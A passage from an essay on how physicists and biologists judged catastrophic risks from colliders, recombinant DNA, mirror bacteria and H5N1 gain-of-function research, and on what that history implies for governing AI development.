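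Ordinary matter contains "up" and "down" quarks. Strange matter would also contain "strange" quarks. A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter, and nobody has observed one. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless because it would repel other nuclei and end up like an ordinary atom. A negatively charged one would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow, perhaps until it had turned the Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

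In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the revised Brookhaven report, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues listed four conditions for strange matter to destroy the Earth. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, tiny lumps of it (strangelets) would have to survive for a while, the stable form would have to have a negative charge, and a collision would have to be able to make such a lump. They gave theoretical reasons to doubt all four. For instance, they expected RHIC to be less likely to produce strangelets than the lower-energy collisions that physicists had already run without incident.

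Both reviews also used evidence from nature. Cosmic rays, which include fast heavy nuclei, constantly strike the Moon, which has no atmosphere to stop them. Jaffe and colleagues estimate that iron nuclei have hit iron on the lunar surface about 10²⁸ times at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator. RHIC would produce about 200 billion gold collisions in ten years. If collisions like these readily made dangerous strangelets, a strangelet would have converted the Moon long ago.

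The same method gives an even stronger result for vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which empty space flips into a more stable state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything. About 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions have happened close enough, and long enough ago, for their effects to have reached Earth. Dividing RHIC's 200 billion collisions by that number gives an upper bound of 2 in 10³⁶ on the chance that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay.

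For strangelets, the comparison with the Moon has a weakness. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the debris flies on at almost the speed of light, and any strangelet in it would probably break up in its next collision. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet intact and nearly at rest, surrounded by matter. The CERN review, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999), therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, sometimes head-on. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into the gas clouds that form stars, and the stars would eventually blow up. Astronomers would have noticed if such explosions had raised the rate of supernovae by half. The three physicists used this to calculate that the chance of disaster was less than 1 in 10¹⁹ per collision, or 2 in 100 million over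 RHIC's ten-year life. If a strangelet took up to a billion years to consume the Earth, the bound was 100 times weaker.

Jaffe and colleagues point out that this argument has a gap too. A strangelet that lived for slightly more than a ten-millionth of a second would decay in space before it reached a star, but might survive long enough at RHIC to do harm. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent identified further gaps in the evidence from nature, though none of them weakened the theoretical case that negative strangelets do not exist. The Brookhaven panel's bounds based on the Moon's survival ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how cautious the assumptions were.

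The physicists interpreted such numbers carelessly. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". If the risk were as high as their bound allowed, the collider would produce one dangerous event every 500 million years on average, so the chance of it destroying the Earth within that time would be about 63%. The first version of the Brookhaven report called a bound of about 1 in 10,000 "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the revised report dropped that judgement, left open what risk would be acceptable and rested its case on theory.

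As Kent understands it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version. The government had the power to stop the collider, but as far as he knew, Brookhaven never asked it for a new authorisation. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected report.

### 120 expected deaths

Kent starts his objection by multiplying the bounds on the risk by the world's population, then about six billion. The main CERN bound, 2 in 100 million, gives up to 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious Brookhaven bound gives up to 60,000. Alvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN group, told *New Scientist* that this multiplication was "absurd".

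De Rújula was partly right. An upper bound is not an estimate, and Kent himself says that the true risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct. But Kent was asking whether the bound would be reassuring enough by itself, as both groups had at first suggested. He supposes that the risk equals the bound and asks whether people would still want to go ahead. Standard risk analysis treats a small chance of a huge loss as at least as bad as losing the average amount for certain, which is why people buy insurance at a price that leaves the insurer a profit. A 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone is then at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Kent thinks it is clear that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public, whatever physicists stood to learn from it.

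He then derives a limit from existing policy. British rules on the disposal of solid nuclear waste capped the risk of an accident that might kill about five people at one in a million per year. The world's population is roughly a billion times larger than five, so a consistent limit for killing everyone would be a billion times stricter, at 1 in 10¹⁵ per year. This limit places no value on future generations. If ten billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives for a century, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. Counting those lives makes the limit another ten million times stricter, at 1 in 10²² per year.

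The table puts the figures on one scale and counts only people alive at the time, 2.3 billion for Compton and six billion for the rest.

| Figure | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Compton's reported limit for the bomb | 3 in a million | 6,900 |
| Weakest Moon bound, Jaffe and colleagues, ten years | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Main supernova bound, Dar and colleagues, ten years | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
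| Strongest Moon bound, Jaffe and colleagues, ten years | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Kent's limit without future lives, ten years | 1 in 100 trillion | 0.00006 |

Kent answers several objections to his limits. One is that they ignore the benefits of research, which might include a discovery that saves many lives. He accepts that benefits could justify a risk that is not negligible, but says that nobody had made that case for RHIC. Another objection is that such strict limits would stop almost everything. He replies that people who claim this should first give examples, and that more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could almost certainly have tightened the bounds for RHIC. Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid,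 roughly one in a billion per year. Kent finds this irrational, and compares it to excusing an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent because everyone alive will probably die within 120 years anyway.

He cares less about his exact limits than about how they are set. He wants society to agree on acceptable risks before anyone proposes a particular experiment. He also wants experts with no stake in the experiment to start studying whether it meets those limits long before it is due to begin. At Brookhaven, the laboratory's director chose the reviewers when the machine was almost ready, and they had no agreed limit to apply. Their conclusion was probably right, but the process would have given little protection if they had been wrong.

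### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Limits as strict as Kent's raise a further difficulty, since it is hard to be that sure of any argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, begin with an imaginary report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The figure is true only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The total risk is then

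P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound, which is one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the experts have made a mistake.

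One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. A mistake can be in the theory, in the model that applies it to the case, or in the arithmetic. The American designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory and knew that lives depended on the result, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so they expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

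The safety argument Brookhaven relied on to run RHIC also had a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Even if catastrophes of this kind were common in the universe, anyone able to ask the question would be living on a planet that had escaped them. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

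The correction's weak point is that it depends on the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong. A mistake in the argument doesn't make the experiment dangerous. If that chance is one in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, the total risk stays at about one in a billion and the correction makes almost no difference. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody knows what value to use, but reply that anyone who wants to proceed needs an argument for a very low one. Their example is CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine that was about to start. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and only 1 in 10,000 safety arguments of such quality contained a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error would still have to be below 0.15%. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) likewise concludes that the upper limit on the LHC's risk depends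 mostly on the chance that its safety assessment is flawed.

Critics have said that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that holding on to the pencil is just as likely to end the world, since there is no plausible mechanism either way, so the two risks cancel out. They also consider the chance that their own method is wrong. If that chance were 90%, the estimate in their example would still rise from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

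Any single safety argument may be flawed, so the practical remedy is to have several independent ones, all of which would have to fail for a catastrophe to happen. The LHC's critics feared that it would create microscopic black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued in 2008 that such black holes would evaporate almost at once. Even if they didn't, they would keep an electric charge, and we would already have seen the effects of charged black holes made by cosmic rays. If the black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this structure but did not think it was enough. They wanted people from outside theoretical physics to join the assessment, and a "red team" to argue for the danger.

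This makes Kent's limits very hard to meet. If a safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, keeping the total risk below 1 in 10¹⁵ requires the chance of disaster given a flaw to be below 1 in 10¹². A single safety report can hardly justify that. Anyone who takes both papers seriously must collect independent arguments for years, accept a looser limit, or give up some experiments that are almost certainly harmless.

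### The suits against the Large Hadron Collider

Opponents of the LHC asked several courts to order it stopped. Johnson (2009) found in *The Black Hole Case* that none of the suits had led to a court opinion on whether the machine was safe.

CERN is an intergovernmental organisation, and its treaties give it immunity from legal process in Switzerland and France, the countries where it operates. A Swiss court dismissed a suit in 2008 for that reason. In Germany, the plaintiffs sued their own government to make it use its vote in CERN's council to prevent full-power operation. They lost and appealed to the Federal Constitutional Court, where the case was still pending in early 2009. The European Court of Human Rights refused a request for interim measures in a brief email that gave no reasons.

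In Hawaii, Walter Wagner, whose letter had started the Brookhaven dispute, sued the US Department of Energy together with Luis Sancho. They argued that the government was helping to pay for the LHC and therefore owed the public an environmental impact statement. Judge Helen Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but she dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction because the federal contribution was too small a part of the project for the environmental statute to apply. She suggested that such a disagreement belonged in the political process. If Wagner and Sancho had won, American participation would have paused only until the government had written the statement.

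A court with jurisdiction would still have faced a hard case. American courts rarely issue an injunction against a risk alone. In most injunction cases the facts are fairly clear and the dispute is about the law, but here the judge would have had to decide whether an injury would happen at all. Johnson did find exceptions, including a federal court that blocked a homeless shelter next to a psychiatric hospital because it put patients at significant risk. That court held that judges may act before a threat to life results in injury. Usually, though, a regulator deals with dangers of this kind, and no agency set safety standards for particle accelerators. Impartial expert witnesses would also have been hard to find, because almost everyone who understood the physics either depended on the field for a career or was afraid of the machine.

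CERN's member states each had one vote on its council and could have stopped the LHC there, but they let it go ahead. John Ellis, a CERN physicist, told colleagues in 2008 that the best way to end the argument was to get the collider working, since everyone would know within weeks that the safety report had been right. Johnson objects that a few quiet weeks would end the public debate without showing whether the collider was safe, because in the disaster scenarios a tiny black hole could grow slowly and unnoticed inside the Earth for a long time.

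### Why AI has no such bound

The physicists could name the mechanism they feared, write down the conditions for it and look for places where those conditions had already occurred naturally. AI researchers cannot do this for the loss of control over a very capable system. AI Impacts points out that they have no theory of intelligence as well founded as nuclear physics, and that nobody has ever dealt with an intelligence more capable than all of humanity. They also have no natural evidence comparable to the Moon's survival of cosmic-ray collisions. In a lawsuit to halt AI development today, both sides would therefore bring a different kind of evidence from that in Wagner's case.

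The missing theory is not a good reason for companies to ignore the warnings. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warnings against the 1986 launch. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. The paper adds that the claimed probabilities for AI are "very far from tiny", so the usual objection to acting on tiny probabilities, that it would forbid almost anything if the imagined disaster were large enough, doesn't apply.

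The low end of the median AI researcher's answer, 5%, is 2.5 million times the CERN bound that Kent thought too high. It is also much less firmly grounded, because it is an opinion and wasn't derived from observations. Adding one in 100,000 to correct for flawed arguments would only raise a 10% risk to 10.001%. When an estimate is that high, doubts about the reasoning could just as well lower it.

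Brookhaven could defend its claim that the experiment was safe with physics that outsiders could check. An AI company whose own staff put the risk at several percent has to argue that the benefits justify that risk or that its precautions will greatly reduce it. Governments could still follow Kent's advice and agree on a risk limit before the next training run, but nobody could yet calculate whether the run was within it.

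## Biologists who halted their own research

Biologists have twice halted experiments because some of the people who wanted to do them feared a catastrophe. In the 1970s they paused some work with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Since 2024 they appear to have stopped trying to build "mirror" bacteria, which might be able to infect almost any living thing. Unlike the collider physicists, they had no theory that could put an upper limit on the risk, and in both cases they stopped because they could not rule out a disaster.

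### The moratorium of 1974

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*. Other scientists feared that the altered bacteria might escape from the laboratory and, according to AI Impacts, persuaded him to halt the experiment.

The National Academy of Sciences then asked Berg to chair a committee on the danger. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists to postpone two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The paper also called for an international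 meeting early the next year, which gave the halt a likely end point.

Nobody had the power to enforce the halt. Some biologists disagreed with the request, but they all complied. The 11 people who signed the letter asking for the halt included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique and were among the few who could easily have broken the halt.

### What the scientists agreed at Asilomar

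The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues describe it in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* as a meeting "of involved scientists". Most of the roughly 140 participants were biologists, with some lawyers, physicians and policymakers. The organisers invited 12 journalists, possibly because they feared accusations of a cover-up so soon after the Watergate scandal. No delegates represented the towns where the laboratories stood.

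The participants agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of precaution.

| Level of risk | Experiments it covers | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazard accurately and expect it to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
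| Low | The organism is new, but the evidence suggests it is not appreciably more dangerous than the original | No pipetting by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that produces a fine spray |
| Moderate | The organism might cause significant disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air flowing into the room, bacteria that survive poorly outside it |
| High | The disease or disruption could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

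For example, DNA from mammals and birds needed moderate precautions because it might contain hidden viruses that could infect people. DNA from cold-blooded animals usually needed only low precautions. The participants also postponed three kinds of experiment: copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

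The most original precaution was to use bacteria and carrier DNA weakened so that they would probably die if they escaped. The participants thought this could make the experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", but they wanted researchers to test the weakened strains before relying on them.

The biologists admitted that they had little information about how laboratory bacteria survived outside the laboratory, and none about whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect animals. Molecular biologists who made recombinant DNA did not usually study such questions. They therefore sorted experiments into levels partly by guesswork, and called the levels provisional. They wanted the strictest precautions at the start, with changes as evidence came in. Even so, a researcher could use the levels to find out whether and how to do a planned experiment, which was not possible with Compton's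 figure of three in a million.

### Federal rules that did not bind companies

On 23 June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, turned the advice into detailed guidelines. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes their aim as eliminating or minimising any hazardous consequences of the research. Scientists now had to follow the guidelines to get a grant, so compliance depended much less on goodwill than it had during the voluntary halt.

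However, NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* governed only research that the agency supported, so companies using their own money could choose whether to follow them. Boyer co-founded one such company, Genentech, in 1976 to make drugs with the technique. A federal committee considered how to extend the guidelines to private research and recommended legislation in March 1977, but Congress never passed it. NIH therefore had the least control over large-scale industrial use, which the Asilomar participants had warned might cause serious problems.

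### The Cambridge review board

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did bind companies. Its mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned from a newspaper that Harvard planned to build a special laboratory there for recombinant DNA. He held a hearing on the day NIH issued its guidelines. According to *From Controversy to Cure*, he asked the visiting researchers, "Do scientists ever exercise poor judgment? Do they ever have accidents?"

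Vellucci wanted a two-year moratorium. After a second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The moratorium covered experiments that needed NIH's two highest levels of physical containment, P3 and P4, which roughly match Asilomar's moderate and high levels. Less dangerous work could continue.

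The council also created a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise it. Some people wanted the board to include supporters and opponents of the research, along with a few neutral citizens. The city manager, James Sullivan, wrote in a City of Cambridge letter (1976) that he had rejected this plan because it would set the two camps against each other. He also saw a problem in letting "scientists who have a self interest in experimentation" control the board. The letter names his first choices, who included the city's health commissioner, a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee and a nun.

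While the board worked, supporters of the research told it that the federal guidelines were enough and that the city should lift its ban. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA There Is Time to Think* (1976) lists the benefits they promised: crops that could take nitrogen from the air, a better understanding of cancer and cheaper insulin. The newspaper supported continuing the moratorium because of the possible biohazards. George Wald, a Nobel Prize-winning Harvard biologist, still opposed the research in January 1977.

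That month the board recommended that the work go ahead under the federal guidelines, with some extra conditions. Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that Vellucci asked for another 90 days of moratorium and got 30. On 7 February the council put the recommendations into law by nine votes to none. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* notes that even Vellucci voted for them.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) covers "all" recombinant DNA experiments in the city, whoever pays for them. A company in Cambridge therefore had to obey guidelines that it could have treated as advice in most other places. The main additions were:

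- A city committee had to review every proposal and could inspect the laboratories.
- Each institution's own safety committee needed at least one member from the community with no ties to the institution.
- Work at the P3 level had to use specially weakened bacteria, and anything that NIH classed as more hazardous was forbidden.
- Institutions had to test the new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, check whether bacteria were surviving in their workers' bodies, and report any unusual illness.

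The fine for a violation was $200 a day, which Harvard could easily have afforded. But the health commissioner could also close the laboratory, so someone outside science had the power to stop the work.

The board and the scientists reached much the same conclusion, but that alone does not make the exercise unnecessary.

The council required health checks that the Asilomar participants had only recommended, and it gave residents a say in how laboratories applied the rules. The case doesn't show what would have happened if the board had voted for a ban, since Harvard and its scientists found the actual decision acceptable.

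The moratorium lasted seven months and probably did little to delay research. *Town-Gown Relations* notes that Harvard went on building the laboratory it needed after the vote. The rules evidently did not keep industry away either. In 1980 the council revived the board to study commercial manufacture. *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reports that some people wanted to restrict it tightly. Cambridge Day even credits the 1976 debate with leading to the biotechnology boom in the city's Kendall Square, though that may overstate the debate's effect.

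### Whether the scientists overestimated the risk

Sullivan's worry about self-interest applies to Asilomar too. Most of the people who decided how much danger to accept wanted to do the experiments, and the neighbours who would share the danger had no vote. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* calls the meeting a watershed in regulation but says that its broader implications remain controversial. In the scientists' defence, they had stopped before anyone made them, and few other people could have said which experiments were dangerous. That is a good reason to have them at the meeting, but it does not explain why they should have made the decision among themselves.

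They may also have been more cautious than necessary. Recombinant DNA experiments proved mostly safe, and regulators gradually relaxed many of the rules. AI Impacts quotes Berg as saying in 2007 that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, but "had no data as a basis for deciding" and had sensibly chosen the prudent approach. In 2015 he said the committee members had believed there was probably little or no risk, but "nobody could say zero risk".

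These remarks are not entirely consistent. If the members privately thought the risk was tiny, they did not overestimate it by much. They seem to have stopped because they could not rule out a disaster and could learn more without giving up much. By that reasoning, the later safety record doesn't make the halt a mistake. The early record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers were using weakened bacteria and avoiding the most dangerous experiments. The record from the years after the rules loosened is better evidence.

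### Bacteria in the mirror

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, called "left-handed" and "right-handed." Life on Earth consistently uses left-handed amino acids to build proteins and right-handed nucleotides to build DNA. Because these molecules work by fitting together, a reversed one doesn't fit its usual partners. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala compares them to gloves: "My left glove won't fit my right hand."

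Chemists already make mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body is slow to break them down. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of such molecules and could reproduce. Evolution could not produce one because it would have to reverse every molecule at once. Scientists might eventually build one, and in 2019 the US National Science Foundation made two grants linked to this goal, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’*. *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*, from the aggregator Particle News, puts their total at nearly $4 million.

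In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They wrote that most of them had at first doubted this. Some had a long-term goal of creating such bacteria. They were arguing against their own plans, which makes their warning more credible than one from people with nothing to give up.

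Their argument starts from the fact that bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs. A healthy immune system clears them, but it relies on molecules that recognise them by their shape. To produce antibodies, for example, it usually has to cut up a foreign protein and display the pieces. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably provoke antibodies. Mirror bacteria might therefore multiply unchecked in people, other animals and possibly plants.

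Outside the body, the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have trouble using some ordinary nutrients, which have the wrong handedness. But common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and engineers could give mirror bacteria the ability to use ordinary glucose. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would invade many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

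Nobody has observed a mirror bacterium, so the evidence comes from individual molecules and from what biologists know about ordinary bacteria. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026) ("The danger of mirror life") reports that, according to British scientific advisers, reversed molecules might help a bacterium escape the immune system but also make it worse at infecting cells. Michael Kay, one of the 38, says in IFLScience's *What Are Mirror Bacteria and Are They a Threat to Humanity* that there isn't enough information to estimate the risk definitively.

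The scientists at Asilomar had known similarly little and chosen containment. Adamala and colleagues reject that solution because laboratories have accidents and a weakened bacterium can evolve. Even if it never did, anyone who knew how to build a weakened mirror bacterium could fairly easily build one without the safeguards. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some places, but nobody could spread them through every ecosystem.

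The benefits of creating mirror bacteria are small. They could produce mirror drugs, but chemists can make those drugs in other ways. Adamala and colleagues therefore want to ban research that aims to create mirror organisms and limit a few steps that lead there, such as making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They want no new restrictions on individual mirror molecules used for other purposes, and want most research on synthetic cells to continue.

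### From a warning to a rule

Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. More than 150 experts met in Paris that June, and another conference followed in Singapore in September 2026.

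Many of these efforts are connected to the people who gave the warning. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that works with them, supported the workshop behind the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). These connections are a reason not to count every meeting as independent confirmation of the danger, though they don't discredit the workshop.

Scientists disagree mainly about work that stops short of a living mirror cell. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a meeting where the organisers polled 125 participants and found divergent views. One difficult case is the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, so a mirror version might produce useful drugs cheaply, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. ECOticias quotes the journalist Mark Peplow, who found that "pretty much everybody agrees" about the danger of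 mirror cells but that there is "broad debate" about limits on the research leading up to them. In March 2026 a scientific board that advises the UN Secretary-General called for a global forum to settle such limits.

Researchers who oppose broad limits have a reasonable case, because a mirror cell is at least a decade away and a rule against its components could obstruct work on medicines now. But a rule that forbids only the last step in making one might come too late, because by then many laboratories would have everything they needed. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that secrecy would not work either, since the materials and skills are available worldwide, and that the United States should begin by engaging China.

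In July 2026 the US government forbade federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. The ban is in a footnote to the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which mainly covers research that makes pathogens more dangerous, including the experiments that made flu viruses more transmissible. An independent body must review work that might lead to a forbidden result. The policy does not cover companies that spend their own money, and according to another footnote, stopping privately funded research would take further legislation. NIH's first guidelines, issued half a century earlier, did not cover such companies either.

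Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) ("New US rules on high-risk pathogen research divide scientists") reports that no government has passed a law against mirror life. Two private funders, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have partly made up for the lack of a law by saying they will not pay for work aimed at creating mirror organisms.

### Why the halts held

Few laboratories could do either kind of work, so their scientists knew one another and would probably have heard about a violation. Little money depended on the work, because the biotechnology industry hardly existed in 1974 and nobody sells anything that requires a mirror bacterium. In both cases the scientists named particular experiments to avoid and left most of the field free to continue, so a biologist who complied could still have a career.

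Having few researchers and little money at stake doesn't guarantee a halt, though. The astronomers who wanted to send messages into space met both conditions and could easily tell sending from listening, yet a group transmitted anyway. The important difference may be that those astronomers did not share their critics' fear, whereas leading biologists called for the halt themselves. Funders then backed the biologists, while no institution ever adopted a rule on messages to space.

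The recombinant DNA moratorium required restraint, because researchers were already able to do the forbidden experiments. It lasted only about seven months before most of the work resumed. The halt on mirror bacteria is open-ended, but so far it has been easy to keep, since nobody knows how to make them. It will be harder to keep when a laboratory is within a year or two of success and hopes to be first. The only evidence that everyone has stopped is the word of people who want the halt to succeed.

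AI companies lack most of these advantages. xAI's $20 billion fundraising alone was about 5,000 times the size of the two mirror-life grants. Some AI researchers share the fear, but their companies' leaders have decided to continue, and no outside funder has required a halt as a condition of funding. The dangerous work is also hard to separate from the useful work, because improving a model's programming ability makes it a better product and also more capable of building its successor.

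The closest equivalent to a mirror cell is full recursive self-improvement, which Amodei already says no company should attempt. But while a mirror bacterium either reproduces or doesn't, there is no clear point at which full automation of AI research begins, and every step towards it benefits the company commercially. A halt that began only when AI had replaced the last human researcher would be very hard to enforce.

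## Flu viruses made more transmissible, and who could stop the work

The halts on recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria held largely because leading biologists shared the fear behind them, but flu researchers were split. By the time the public heard of the dispute in 2011, two teams had already made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Both teams believed the work would help protect people from a pandemic. Over the next 15 years the US government tried to control such experiments, mostly by deciding which ones to fund.

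### What the experiments were for

H5N1 spreads easily among birds but rarely passes from one person to another. By 2011 it had killed more than half of the few hundred people with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a version that ferrets could catch from one another through the air. Virologists use ferrets because flu affects them much as it affects people. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism a new or stronger ability. Most are harmless, and the dispute is about the few that could make a germ better at causing a pandemic.

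Supporters said the studies had answered the important question of whether H5N1 could become airborne among mammals. Health agencies could now watch wild viruses for similar changes, and other researchers could prepare vaccines and drugs. The altered viruses were also much less deadly to the ferrets. Critics feared that a laboratory worker would catch such a virus and carry it outside, or that someone would use the published papers to make a weapon. They also thought safer experiments could provide most of the benefits.

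In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one high-containment laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that, with his laboratory's precautions, the work would start one less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of more than three million. Lipsitch and Inglesby had started from the record of infections in comparable laboratories, while Fouchier had multiplied the effects of many separate safeguards. His figure is open to the objection Ord and colleagues raised about the colliders, that the chance of a mistake in the argument is far larger than the calculated risk.

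### Who held the power at each step

| Date | Decision | Who could enforce it | Advice or order | Privately funded work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | Request to withhold details of the two studies | Nobody; the authors and journals could refuse | Advice | Covered, but only as advice |
| January 2012 | Flu researchers' moratorium | Nobody | Voluntary promise | Covered if the researcher joined |
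| October 2014 | Federal funding pause | Federal funding agencies | Order on new funding, request to everyone else | Request only |
| December 2017 | Special review of the riskiest proposals | Federal funding agencies | Advice to the agency, which decided | Not covered |
| May 2024 | Wider review policy | Federal funding agencies | Condition of funding | No direct control |
| May 2025 | Executive order suspending funding | The president, through the agencies | Order | Not covered, but a strategy was to follow |
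| July 2026 | Ban on federal funding | Federal funding agencies | Order | Reporting by institutions that take federal money |

In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the US health department, asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the general findings without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop this kind of work for 60 days so that governments and the public could discuss it.

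A meeting at the World Health Organization in February favoured publishing the papers in full. In March the advisory board, after reading revised versions and hearing new evidence, changed its mind. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to six, and both had appeared in full by June. The Dutch government did use a legal power. It required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his paper abroad, then granted one.

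The 60-day moratorium lasted a year. Unlike the biologists who halted recombinant DNA work in 1974, many of its signatories already thought their experiments were safe enough and wanted time to persuade others. According to Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the moratorium ended in January 2013, the month before the US government published new rules. Malakoff and Enserink (2013), in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*, describe the rules as a direct response to the controversy. Scientists had to meet extra conditions to get federal money for certain work on H5N1 or 14 other dangerous agents.

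In September 2014 the government gave universities a role in the checks. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that scientists would have to tell their employers if a project raised concerns, and that an institution could lose federal funding if it failed to assess the project and report to the government. Officials had recently checked a few hundred projects on the 15 agents and found only a handful that needed special attention.

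That summer, accidents had weakened the claim that good laboratories could contain anything. Workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax, the agency had sent another laboratory a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1, and government scientists had found forgotten vials of smallpox. Lipsitch and 17 others called for a halt to work on potential pandemic germs until someone had assessed the risks objectively. A rival group of 37 scientists answered that researchers could do such work safely and that it was essential for preventing disease. The virologist Ian Lipkin signed both statements.

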